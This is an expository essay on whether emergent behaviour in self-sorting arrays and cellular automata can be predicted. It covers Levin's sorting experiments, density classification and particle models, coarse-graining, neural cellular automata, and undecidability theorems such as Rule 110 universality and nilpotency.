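| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

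Selection sort makes about one error per frozen element because the other elements can jump over it. They end up in order, and only the frozen element is out of place.

One of the results for movable elements doesn't fit the published rule. In a finished bubble sort, two neighbours can stay out of order only if neither can start a swap, so both must be frozen. Three frozen elements form at most two neighbouring pairs, so there should be at most two errors, but the paper reports an average of 2.64. Some runs may have stopped early, or the program may differ from its description. The team has published the code, so someone could check both explanations.

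Zhang and colleagues attach more importance to what they call delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal to get closer later. They measure progress by sortedness, the share of elements that are larger than their left neighbour. Sortedness sometimes fell during a run and then rose again, and their index compares the gain with the drop before it. For bubble sort, the index rose from 0.24 with no frozen elements to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Because backtracking increased with the number of frozen elements, the team argues that it was a response to them rather than random wandering.

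But sortedness can fall while the array is steadily getting closer to sorted. In the array 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3, with only one pair in order but two inversions instead of three. Measured by inversions, bubble and insertion sort never move away from the goal, with or without frozen elements. Their elements can't take detours either, because they cannot pass an immovable neighbour. Selection sort's elements can pass one, but for that algorithm the team found no clear relation between the index and the number of frozen elements. The rise in the index for bubble and insertion sort therefore needs an explanation other than detours around frozen elements.

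### Clustering by algorithm

The result that attracted most attention was that, in mixed arrays, elements with the same algorithm tended to gather during sorting, even though no element can detect which algorithm another uses. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the share of elements whose neighbour used the same algorithm. With two equally common algorithms assigned at random, the share starts near 0.5 and returns there once the numbers are in order, but it rose to a peak in between. As a control, the team labelled elements as two types but gave them all the same algorithm.

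| Mixture | Peak | Peak in the control | Time of the peak, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The peak should be compared with the control rather than with 0.5, because the share in a random array of 100 elements typically varies by about 0.05 either way, and its highest value over a long run will be well above the average. Measured against the control, the effect is statistically significant but modest, at 0.04 to 0.12, or about four to twelve extra matching pairs out of 99. A mixture of all three algorithms peaked at 0.62, compared with about 0.33 for a random arrangement of that mixture.

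The team first attributed this to speed. If selection elements reach their positions sooner, they will collect in some parts of the array while slower elements collect in others. Suppose four-fifths of the elements in one half use selection and four-fifths in the other half use bubble sort. Neighbours then use the same algorithm 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, even though no element has responded to another's algorithm.

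To test this, the team used only the values 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, so that sorting would not have to break up the clusters. In the mixtures with selection sort, the clustering now lasted to the end, and its final value averaged 0.65 with bubble sort and 0.70 with insertion sort. The team concluded that the difference in efficiency "can be the explanation". This is plausible, because sorting does not require elements with equal values to change places after the faster ones have arrived. The team also wrote that both final values exceed the earlier peaks, but 0.65 is lower than 0.72.

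When bubble sort and selection sort shared an array but sorted in opposite directions, neither could finish, and the array settled between the two orders. Bubble sort narrowly prevailed, even though it was slower on its own, needing more than twice as many swaps as selection sort.

### Competence or consequence

Zhang and colleagues count a state as a system's goal if the system can, at least to some extent, reach it despite obstacles. By this definition, a self-sorting array has a goal, and one can test its competence as one would an animal's, by putting obstacles in its way. Levin's argument holds even if the effects are small. Programmers had studied these algorithms for decades, and the code is too short to hide a mechanism, yet apparently nobody had noticed that mixed arrays cluster. If ten lines of code can have tendencies that programmers never looked for, reading the parts of a robot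 swarm or a living tissue is a poor way to find out what the whole will do. The paper accepts that everything follows from the rules ("There is no magic here") but argues that people need other concepts to predict it.

Published criticism is sparse and informal. Forum user vladiim, drawing on a podcast by Brett Hall, argues in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that giving each element its own algorithm changes what is being studied. vladiim would group the result with the Game of Life and other systems of simple agents, where unexpected patterns are routine. This criticism is fair, although the paper states the change openly. The post goes too far in saying that agents with different strategies will "of course" separate, since bubble and insertion elements barely separated.

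Chaiken (2025), a computer scientist, is more sympathetic in *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces*. He hopes that Levin's examples will lead to new mathematics, but he also thinks that similar local interactions produce interesting patterns "quite generally", and that the hard problem is to predict them without simulation. He describes the runs as "randomized parallel sorting algorithms", but the sorting paper stresses that its algorithms are deterministic, so chance can't help them past an obstacle. However, each element ran as a separate thread, and the computer can schedule threads differently from run to run. The order of moves matters too, so the written algorithm is not the whole rule.

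The evidence suggests that these are ordinary consequences of the algorithms. The swap counts and the errors around immovable elements can be derived in a few lines. Speed probably accounts for much of the clustering, though there seems to be no formula for how much clustering occurs. The paper also claims that clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. That claim fails by the paper's own definition of a goal, because the team did not disturb the clusters and check whether the value came back. Levin's practical advice still holds, because someone has to think of a question before anyone can derive the answer, and the experiments suggested what to derive.

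### Surprise and unpredictability in principle

How surprising a result is depends on what people have already worked out. The average of 2,475 swaps is easy to calculate by counting inversions, but someone who hasn't thought of that would have to measure it. The claim that a result is unpredictable in principle is much stronger, because it covers every possible method of prediction, including those nobody has found.

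The rule for Langton's ant is fully known, but the ant's long-run path is hard to predict from it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says that a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not predict that path today without simulating it step by step. This doesn't rule out finding a shortcut later. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out that if the highway conjecture is true, an algorithm can answer any question about the ant's future from a finite start, such as whether it will ever visit a given square. The algorithm runs the ant until the highway appears and calculates the rest. The irregular phase before the highway may be very long, and whether it has a shortcut is the question of computational irreducibility. Even if it has none, the ant could be predictable in principle.

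The ant can also be unpredictable in the stronger sense. Etse recounts how Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged black and white squares so that the ant's path computes the output of a logic circuit. By joining such circuits, they showed that the ant can carry out any computation, which implies that some questions about its path are undecidable. If the highway conjecture is true, those questions can arise only for starts with infinitely many squares of each colour, and the path from any other start is predictable in principle.

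## Predicting behaviour from patterns larger than a cell

Once Langton's ant is on the highway, you can predict where it will be without applying its two-line rule again. After another 104 million moves, it will be two million squares further along its diagonal. The prediction uses a pattern larger than a cell, which moves by a simpler rule. Several researchers have looked for such patterns in automata that don't settle into one repeating cycle, and some have measured how well the patterns predict what the whole grid will do.

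### A vote that no cell can count

Density classification is a well-studied example. A ring of cells starts with a random mixture of ones and zeros, and every cell must end up with whichever value was in the majority at the start. A program that can read the whole ring can simply count the values, but a cell can't because it reads only a few neighbours and stores a single bit.

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, used rings of 149 cells, an odd number that rules out ties. Each cell reads itself and three neighbours on either side, so the rule table has 128 lines. The ring has 298 steps to reach all ones or all zeros. An obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority value among the seven cells it reads, scored zero on random starts because solid blocks of ones and zeros soon form and the borders between them never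 move.

There are 2^128 possible tables, so the team searched with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 100 random tables, tests each on 100 starting rings and keeps the best 20. It then splices pairs of these together, flips a few bits at random and repeats for 100 generations. Of 300 searches, 11 ended with rules that gave the same answer almost every time. Another 280 produced rules that give one answer by default, but switch to the other if the ring contains a solid block of the opposite value about as wide as the neighbourhood. Two typical rules of this kind were right on about 65% of random starts with 149 cells but only about 50% with 999. That is no better than guessing, because a long ring nearly always contains such a block, whichever value is in the majority.

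The remaining nine searches found something better. One of their rules scored 77.5% on 149 cells and still scored 72.8% on 999. Its complete table, with each character standing for four lines, is

0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F.

Nothing in these 32 characters suggests how the vote works. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading such a table to using the motion of electrons in a pocket calculator's chip to explain how it computes a square root.

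### Regions, particles and collisions

Watching the rule run is more helpful. Within a few steps, the ring usually divides into three kinds of region: all zeros, all ones, and a checkerboard of alternating values. The team calls these regular domains, patterns that the rule maps to themselves and that can occur anywhere on the ring. Four of the 128 lines prove that they persist. Seven zeros give 0 and seven ones give 1, while 0101010 gives 0 and 1010101 gives 1, so a checkerboard swaps its ones and zeros at every step but remains a checkerboard.

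The boundaries between regions are called particles because they keep their form and most of them travel at constant speed. Here 1/0 means a boundary with ones on its left and zeros on its right, and C stands for the checkerboard. The 1/0 boundary stays still. A 0/1 boundary splits at once into 0/C, which moves left at one cell per step, and C/1, which moves right at the same speed, so a checkerboard grows between them. Of the other two boundaries, 1/C moves right and C/0 moves left, both at three cells per step.

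| Particles that collide | Region that disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 and 0/C | Zeros | 1/C |
| C/1 and 1/0 | Ones | C/0 |
| 1/C and C/0 | Checkerboard | 1/0 |
| 1/C and C/1 | Checkerboard | Ones on both sides, no particle |
| 0/C and C/0 | Checkerboard | Zeros on both sides, no particle |

Each result follows from which regions meet when the region between them disappears. This settles a vote, for example, when a block of 20 zeros is followed by a block of 25 ones, with ones to the left of the pair and zeros to the right. A checkerboard starts to grow where the two blocks meet. It replaces the last of the 20 zeros at step 20, when its left edge becomes a 1/C particle moving right. It replaces the last of the 25 ones at step 25, when its right edge becomes a C/0 particle moving left. The particles collide at step 30, ten cells to the right of where the checkerboard began,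 and leave a stationary 1/0 boundary. The same 45 cells now contain 30 ones and 15 zeros.

The ones led by 5 cells, and now they lead by 15. The same geometry triples any lead, as long as neither block is more than twice as long as the other. If one is, the shorter block disappears. The process repeats between larger and larger blocks until one value fills the ring.

The particles also explain the rule's mistakes. Sometimes the value that started in the minority becomes the majority in the first few steps, before the regions have formed. In one run that began with 48% ones, the regions of ones totalled 65 cells by step 8 and the regions of zeros only 44. In other runs, the regions form with the right majority, but several small islands of the majority value are cut off one at a time. This second kind of mistake becomes more common on longer rings, which is why accuracy falls.

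Another of the nine rules does worse on long rings, falling to 64.1% with 999 cells. This is because its particles, the boundaries between blocks, close in on a block of ones at one cell per step but on a block of zeros at only half a cell per step. In one run, 85 ones therefore disappeared before 64 zeros did.

Crutchfield and colleagues also tested whether the checkerboard contributed to accuracy by flipping the table entries that sustain it in two ancestors of the successful rule. Accuracy stayed at 50% in an ancestor from generation 8, but dropped from 59.5% to 54% in one from generation 17. A pattern can therefore have no effect on accuracy in one rule but improve it in a descendant.

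### Predicting accuracy from particles alone

If the particles carry out the vote, a model that contains only particles should be about as accurate as the automaton. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, built such models for ten evolved rules. Five of the rules came from a search on density classification and five from a search on synchronization, a task in which the whole ring must end up alternating between all ones and all zeros.

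Each model starts at the condensation time, the first step at which the ring consists entirely of regions and particles. The team ran the real automaton from 10,000 random starts to measure how often each kind of particle appears at that step. Each model places particles on the ring at random with those frequencies and moves each one at its constant speed. It calculates which two will meet first, looks up the result in the collision table, and repeats this until no particles are left or time runs out.

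The model simplifies by assuming that particles have no width, collisions take no time and only two particles can collide at once. In the synchronization rules, some collisions can end in more than one way, depending on the exact state of each particle when they meet. The model ignores those states and picks a result at random, using the frequencies recorded from the real automaton as probabilities.

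| Rule, in order of evolution | Density: automaton | Density: model | Synchronization: automaton | Synchronization: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 51.45% | 52.91% | 31.61% | 33.16% |
| 3 | 54.87% | 54.05% | 50.63% | 49.23% |
| 4 | 69.23% | 74.47% | 99.91% | 96.55% |
| 5 | 77.02% | 76.89% | 100.00% | 95.96% |

The model's largest error is about five percentage points, for the fourth density rule. Crutchfield and colleagues traced it to a long-lived pattern that was missing from the model's list of regions. The errors for the last two synchronization rules involve a zigzag region that repeats every four cells. It can't fill a ring of 149 cells, because 149 isn't divisible by four. The model doesn't include this constraint, so it sometimes ends with a ring full of zigzag and counts a failure that can't happen in the real automaton.

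These predictions are good for such a crude model, but they rely on particle frequencies and collision results obtained by running the automaton, so they are not predictions from the rule table alone. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, reduced this dependence a little by proving a limit on how many different results a collision can have. If the recorded results reach that limit, further runs cannot reveal new ones.

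The comparison also covers only averages. A model could be right 77% of the time and still be wrong on different starts than the automaton is. A harder test would give the model the actual particles from each run at the condensation time and have it predict which value will win. This would also remove an ambiguity, because the 1998 paper doesn't explain how a model that begins after the first steps determines which value had the majority at the start.

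### Why no two-state rule is perfect

Better searches have found rules that score higher. The best rule Crutchfield and colleagues report scored 86.3% on 149 cells and 80.4% on 999. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that, in any number of dimensions, no two-state rule can do the task perfectly on grids of every size.

On a ring, a perfect rule has to preserve the majority at every step, because the ring after one step must lead to the same answer as the ring before it. It also has to leave the inside of a solid block unchanged, or the final answer wouldn't last.

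Now consider what happens if the rule changes the number of ones in some repeating pattern, say from 4 in every 10 cells to 5. Joining 100 copies of the pattern and adding a block of 199 ones gives a ring of 1,199 cells with 599 ones, just short of a majority. After one step, the copies contain about 500 ones and the block still contains 199, give or take a few cells where they join. The ones now have a clear majority, so the rule has failed. The same construction works for any other change in the number of ones, with enough copies of the pattern. A perfect rule would therefore have to keep the number of ones constant, but then a mixed ring could never become all ones or all zeros.

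A different form of answer avoids the contradiction. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* proves that an automaton must conserve density to classify it, which Rule 184 does. This rule is a simple model of traffic in which a one is a car, a zero is empty road, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. After about half as many steps as the ring has cells, the cars form a checkerboard, interrupted by blocks of two or more cars if cars were in the majority, or by stretches of two or more empty cells if they were in the minority. This classifies every start correctly, but a checkerboard around a cell doesn't show which value was in the majority. In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, Fukś solved this problem by switching from Rule 184 to Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, which turns the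 whole ring to the right value. The switch needs a clock that counts the steps for all the cells, so this isn't a single local rule.

Nobody can guarantee that a single two-state rule will give the right answer from every starting configuration. Particle models can still predict how often it will, and one can prove that it always does for a narrower class of configurations.

### Grouping cells so that the groups follow a rule

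A particle model is approximate and begins only after the regions have formed. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for a larger-scale description that is exact from the first step. They replaced each block of $N$ neighbouring cells with one larger cell and asked whether the larger cells follow a rule of their own. Let $F$ be one update of the original automaton, $P$ the grouping and $G$ one update of the larger cells. The condition is that

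$$P(F^N(x)) = G(P(x))$$

for every starting row $x$. In words, updating $N$ times and then grouping must give the same result as grouping first and then updating once. If this holds for one update of the larger cells, it holds for any number of them.

In Rule 128, for example, a cell is on at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are on now. We can divide the row into pairs and call a pair on if both its cells are on. After two steps, a cell is on only if it and the two cells on either side of it were on at the start. So a pair is on after two steps only if all six cells in it and its neighbouring pairs were on at the start. If two steps count as one, the pairs therefore follow Rule 128 too.

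Most ways of grouping cells into larger cells discard information needed to predict how the larger cells will change. Suppose we call a pair on if at least one of its cells is on. The rows 111111 and 101010 both become three pairs that are on. After two steps of Rule 128, the middle pair is on in the first case and off in the second, so no rule based only on the states of the pairs can predict both results.

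Checking a grouping takes a finite number of cases, because the state of a block of $N$ cells after $N$ steps depends only on the starting states of that block and its two neighbours. There are 64 combinations for blocks of two cells and 4,096 for blocks of four. If all of them agree, the result holds for every start, any number of steps and a row of any length that divides into such blocks. Checking the rule on small pieces therefore verifies the behaviour of the whole row, but only for the information the grouping keeps.

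Israeli and Goldenfeld reported groupings for automata of every degree of complexity in Wolfram's classification in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Their later, longer study covered all 256 two-state rules with one neighbour on either side and found a grouping for 240. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. The researchers suspect they lacked only the computing power to find groupings for these.

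The value of a grouping depends on what it keeps.

| Rule | Cells per block | Larger-scale rule | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | Rule 150 | Whether the two cells are equal | Which values they have |
| 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | Whether all three cells are on | Every other difference between blocks |
| 184 | 2 | A rule with three states | How many cars are in the pair | Which cell a lone car is in |
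| 110 | 6 | A rule with 63 states | Nearly everything | The difference between two of the 64 patterns |
| 110 | 5 | Rule 0, which turns every cell off | Whether the block has one particular pattern | Everything else |

Rule 146 is the most encouraging case. Its runs look random, and changing a few cells at the start can change the run over an ever wider area. But if the change leaves the same blocks fully on, the larger-scale run, which follows Rule 128, stays exactly the same. Rule 128 is easy to predict because solid stretches of on cells shrink from their edges until they are gone.

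The last line of the table concerns Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. The rule can never produce the sequence 01010, because no arrangement of seven cells updates to it. If a block counts as on only when it has this pattern, every block will be off after the first update. That prediction is correct, but it tells us almost nothing about what the rule will do. The figure of 240 out of 256 counts cases like this as successes, so it overstates how often grouping gives a useful forecast.

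The grouping with 63 states keeps so much detail that running it saves hardly any work. Larger blocks do better. With 12 cells per block, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns, but that still leaves a large table and no way to skip ahead to a distant step.

They also argue that almost every automaton allows some grouping if the blocks are large enough. The table for a large block is huge, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so it has far more structure than a random table of that size. With pairs of cells, they found two-state groupings for about a third of the 256 rules. Among random four-state rules, about one in 16 million allowed a grouping. The general claim is still a conjecture, and some of the evidence for it consists of patterns that can't recur, as with 01010. The researchers tried to exclude such cases by repeating one experiment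 with groupings that split the patterns evenly between two values. They were again more likely to find a grouping when the rule table was more structured.

### Predictions from training and from network size

Another approach is to train a network to predict runs instead of searching for patterns. In a 2020 paper, Springer and Kenyon could set the weights for the Game of Life by hand, but found it hard to train networks to find such weights. More recent models such as LifeGPT learn to predict the next board.

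Neither approach gives much of a shortcut. After $n$ steps of Life, a cell can depend on any cell up to $n$ places away. A network built from 3×3 filters carries information one place per layer, so it generally needs at least $n$ layers to predict $n$ steps. Springer and Kenyon's network has this limit. A model that predicts one board at a time repeats the whole simulation. A trained predictor would provide an intermediate description if it could predict a board many steps ahead while storing less than the full board, and if someone could say what it stored.

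In *Emergent Dynamics in Neural Cellular Automata*, Xu, Pajouheshgar and Süsstrunk (2024) used two numbers known before training, the channels per cell and the hidden units in the network, to try to predict how much a trained NCA's pattern would move. NCAs trained to produce textures such as bubbles or cracks often create patterns that drift, although nobody trained them to move. The team varied the channels from 8 to 128 and the hidden units from 16 to 128, and trained every combination on four textures, which made 512 automata. After letting each one settle, they used a separate network to estimate how far the pattern moved between pictures taken 32 steps apart.

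Textures didn't move when the network had fewer hidden units than channels, and they hardly moved when it had fewer than twice as many. For example, a network with 24 channels and 96 hidden units produced movement, but one with 96 channels and 128 hidden units didn't. The difference between the two numbers correlated with the strength of the movement at about 0.62, which accounts for roughly 39% of the variation. Xu and colleagues recommend at least twice as many hidden units as channels for a moving texture.

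This advice is useful to a designer but explains little. A network with fewer hidden units than channels can change a cell's state in only a limited number of directions, which may suppress movement. But this explanation would put the limit at a ratio of one, not two. The prediction also depends on what the automata are trained to do. Masumori and colleagues' lizards have eight hidden units per channel, well above the recommended ratio, yet they keep still because training rewarded a fixed picture.

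### Testing larger patterns in a trained NCA

The particle models and the exact groupings were made for automata with a finite number of states, but both ideas could apply to a trained NCA. The cell types that Sato and colleagues found in growing lizards could serve as the regions, and the borders between them as the particles. Even if the types look sensible on a map of the lizard, they would still need a rule of their own that predicts what they do next.

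Israeli and Goldenfeld demanded exact agreement, partly because a cell that is either on or off can't be slightly wrong. The numbers in an NCA can be, so a looser condition makes sense:

$$\lVert P(F^T(s)) - G(P(s)) \rVert \le \delta.$$

Here $s$ is the full state of the grid, $F^T$ is $T$ steps of the trained rule, $P$ is the shorter description, $G$ is the rule for that description and $\delta$ is the error we accept. With a random update mask, $G$ must also take the mask as input or predict probabilities. Under the looser condition, errors can build up when $G$ runs for many steps, as they do for a simplified formula.

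An experimenter could test a proposed description before finding $G$ by running two grids that have the same description but different hidden channels, using the same masks for both, and comparing their descriptions later. If the later descriptions differ, the original description omits information needed to predict them, and no choice of $G$ can be right for both grids.

A description that assigns the same value to every grid passes perfectly but is worthless. The description should also predict something people care about, such as whether a lizard's tail will have grown back by step 200, with less computation than running the NCA. The researchers should choose the description using one set of runs and test it on others, including wounds of new sizes and shapes. They should score it run by run and compare it with a simple guess, because if nine wounds in ten heal, always predicting healing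 is right 90% of the time.

The digit classifier of Randazzo and colleagues might be the best place to start, because its task resembles density classification. Its cells also have to agree on one answer by exchanging information with their neighbours, and until they do, regions with different labels share the digit. Researchers could measure how fast the borders between labels move on ordinary digits, then use only those speeds and the borders' positions to predict which label wins when two digits are joined. For a joined 3 and 5, the prediction should usually be 3. A joined 6 and 9 would be harder, because the labels kept oscillating and constant speeds might wrongly predict a steady winner.

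## Theorems on what cannot be predicted from a rule

A shortcut may still exist when a search for particles or groupings fails. Theorems about algorithms can rule one out, but each theorem applies only to the question it states, which may concern one rule or all rules, and a limited or unlimited number of steps. Rule 90 is a useful comparison because it has a complete shortcut.

### A shortcut to distant rows of Rule 90

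In Rule 90, a cell's next value is the XOR of its two neighbours, which we can write as $x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t) \oplus x_{i+1}(t)$. Applying the rule twice gives

$$x_i(t+2) = \big(x_{i-2}(t)\oplus x_i(t)\big)\oplus\big(x_i(t)\oplus x_{i+2}(t)\big) = x_{i-2}(t)\oplus x_{i+2}(t).$$

Over two steps of Rule 90, a cell's own value enters the XOR twice and cancels, so the two steps work like one step with neighbours two places away. By the same argument, four steps work like one step with neighbours four places away, and each further doubling of the number of steps doubles the distance. After 64 steps, a cell's value is the XOR of the starting values of the cells 64 places to its left and right.

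For other numbers of steps, we can write the number as a sum of powers of two and make one jump for each power. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved. A plain simulation has to update one cell at the last step, three at the step before, five before that and so on, which adds up to $t^2$ updates for $t$ steps.

| Steps | Jumps | Starting cells to combine | Updates in a plain simulation |
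|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 96 | 64 + 32 | 4 | 9,216 |
| 100 | 64 + 32 + 4 | 8 | 10,000 |
| 127 | 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 | 128 | 16,129 |

The jumps also explain why a single live cell produces rows with 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4 and 8 live cells. Seven is the sum of three powers of two, 4 + 2 + 1, so the row after seven steps has 2^3 = 8 live cells.

The shortcut works because Rule 90 is additive, which means updating the XOR of two rows gives the XOR of the two updated rows. Only eight of the 256 rules of this form are additive. Kari's lecture notes *Cellular Automata* (2026) give another example, in which each cell adds its right neighbour's value to its own. After 64 steps, each cell's value is the XOR of its own starting value and that of the cell 64 places to its right.

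### Rule 110 can carry out any computation

Rule 110 is short. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell keeps its value. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Matthew Cook proved this while working as Wolfram's research assistant and published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

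The proof shows that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and changes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and tape, whether the machine will halt. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure that converts a machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 appears in the run if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting row of this kind, whether the sequence will appear.

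Cook's conversion uses two intermediate systems. The first, a tag system, repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the end, which depend on the first symbol deleted. The second, a cyclic tag system, has a string of Ys and Ns and a list of strings to add. At each step it deletes the first letter of its string. If that letter was Y, it adds the current list item to the end. Either way, it then moves to the next item, returning to the top after the last. With the list YN, N, the string Y becomes YN, then NN, then N, then the empty string. With longer lists, such systems can imitate any Turing machine.

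The last stage builds the cyclic tag system out of gliders, patterns that travel across a repeating background. Gliders in the middle of the row represent the string, and gliders that represent the list arrive repeatedly from the right. The collision with the first letter of the string lets the next item on the list through if the letter is Y and destroys the item if it is N. Gliders from the left then make newly added letters stationary. Cook shows that every collision has the required result if the gliders start with the right spacing. His procedure also makes the length of every item a multiple of six, because otherwise the gliders that follow a deleted item could hit the next letter out of step.

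*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives details missing from the original proof, including how to read the machine's state from the row and how many steps of Rule 110 correspond to one step of the machine.

The starting rows in Cook's proof have a finite middle section, with nonblank patterns that repeat forever to its left and right. The Game of Life needs no such background. According to Kari's notes, Conway showed that no algorithm can decide whether a given finite Life pattern will eventually die out.

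The universality theorem rules out a single method that predicts the outcome of every start, but it doesn't establish how hard any particular start is to predict. For example, the background on which Cook's gliders travel repeats every seven steps, so anyone can work out what a row containing only that background will look like after a billion steps.

### The cost of looking t steps ahead

Simulation can answer any question about the first $t$ steps, but a faster method might exist. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

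P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. Some of these problems become much faster when many processors share the work. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but half a million processors can add them in pairs and finish in 20 rounds. The class NC contains the problems that can be solved in a number of rounds bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's length, using a number of processors bounded by a power of the length itself. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC, because its shortcut leaves only a list of cells to combine in pairs. A problem in P is P-complete if showing that it is in NC would show that every other problem in P is too.

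*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) states that, unless P = NC, no polynomial amount of parallel hardware can predict Rule 110's behavior in a polylogarithmic number of rounds. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it.

This result required an efficient simulation as well as universality. Cook's original conversion stored numbers as long runs of identical symbols, so the number of Rule 110 steps could grow exponentially with the number of machine steps. With that much slowdown, a rule could be universal and still be easy to predict, because even a fast prediction method would take a long time to cover exponentially many steps. Neary and Woods found a conversion that keeps track of the order of the symbols and needs only polynomially many Rule 110 steps. For $t$ machine steps, *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives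 a bound proportional to $t^3\log t$ and mentions an improvement to $t^2\log t$.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on machine-learning problems that seem to need long chains of steps, skips this point when it infers from the universality of Rule 110 that predicting a cell requires simulating every step in sequence. P-completeness supports that conclusion better, but it still leaves room for smaller parallel speedups. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* examines these speedups for automata that model fluids as moving particles. Under an assumption similar to P ≠ NC, it shows that the parallel time needed to predict $t$ steps can't grow more slowly than roughly $\sqrt t$. That bound would still allow a million steps to be predicted in about a thousand parallel rounds.

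A cell's value after $t$ steps depends on only $2t+1$ starting cells, so the result of Neary and Woods doesn't require an infinite row. This result is the limit on prediction most relevant to the finite grids people run.

### Does every start die out?

The next theorem concerns all rules at once. An automaton is nilpotent if every start eventually leads to the same uniform state, in which all cells have the same value. In *Nilpotency and periodic points in non-uniform cellular automata*, Kamilya and Kari (2021) call this the simplest possible dynamics and note that all starts reach the uniform state within some fixed number of steps. Rule 0, which turns every cell off, is nilpotent. Rule 128 isn't, because a row with every cell on stays that way.

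In 1992 Jarkko Kari proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one-dimensional rule is nilpotent. His proof relies on an older result about covering an infinite plane with square tiles that have coloured edges. The tiles come in a finite set of designs, with unlimited copies of each. Touching edges must match, and no tile may be rotated. Robert Berger proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every set of designs, whether such a covering exists.

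*Undecidable problems concerning CA* (2026) presents the argument in two dimensions, where it is easiest to follow. Any set of tiles can be turned into an automaton whose cells each hold either one of the tiles or an extra state $q$. A cell keeps its tile if its four nearest neighbours also hold tiles and all the edges match. Otherwise it changes to $q$.

- If the tiles can cover the plane, a correct covering is a start that never changes, so the automaton isn't nilpotent.
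- If they can't, there is some size $n$ for which they can't even cover an $n \times n$ square. Every $n \times n$ square of the grid then contains a $q$ after one step. Any cell beside a $q$ becomes $q$ too, so the whole grid soon holds nothing else, and the automaton is nilpotent.

An algorithm that decided nilpotency would therefore also solve the tiling problem, which no algorithm can do. To get the result in one dimension, Kari used tile sets in which the tile above and the tile to the left allow at most one choice for the next tile. Each diagonal of the tiling then determines the next. The row of cells holds one diagonal, and each step of the automaton computes the following one, putting $q$ wherever no tile fits.

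If a rule is nilpotent, a program can confirm it. For a rule with one neighbour on either side, the program tries $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. For each $t$, it checks whether every possible block of $2t+1$ cells leads to the same value in the middle after $t$ steps, and whether a uniform row of that value stays unchanged. If the rule isn't nilpotent, this search never ends. We can't compute a point at which to give up, because no computable function of the number of states gives an upper limit on how long nilpotent rules take to die out.

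Every rule is either nilpotent or not, and for many rules the answer is obvious. There are only 256 rules with two states and one neighbour on either side, so a list of answers would settle the question for all of them. The theorem applies because there are infinitely many possible tile sets and infinitely many rules built from them.

### Properties of the long run

Kari extended the result in 1994 to almost everything one might ask about the states that keep turning up. The limit set of an automaton contains the configurations (complete states of the grid) that can occur after any number of steps, however large. If $F$ is one update and $X$ the set of all configurations, it is

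$$\Omega = \bigcap_{t\ge 0} F^t(X).$$

The limit set of a nilpotent automaton contains only the uniform state. *Limit sets* (2026) works out the limit set of Rule 128, in which a cell stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. Any gap between two on cells widens by one cell on each side at every step. After $t$ steps, all gaps are at least $2t+1$ cells wide, so a gap of any given width eventually becomes impossible. The limit set therefore consists of the rows whose on cells form a single unbroken stretch, including the all-on and all-off rows.

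Kari proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of limit sets. A property is non-trivial if some automata have it and others don't. It is a property of the limit set if any two automata with the same limit set either both have it or both lack it. One example is whether a given pattern can appear arbitrarily late. Rice proved the analogous theorem in 1953 for the functions that computer programs compute.

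*Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) explains the construction and adapts it to cells with only two states. Suppose an algorithm could decide some property. We choose two automata, $A$ and $B$, of which only $A$ has the property. Let $N$ be an automaton with a state that, like $q$, spreads to every cell that reads it. We want to know whether $N$ is nilpotent. We build a combined automaton for $A$ that can also store a compressed row. Beside the stored row, it runs $N$ and a timer that makes all cells release the row at the same moment, after as long a delay as we like. If $N$ produces its spreading state, that state erases the stored row. We then build the same machine with $B$ in place of $A$.

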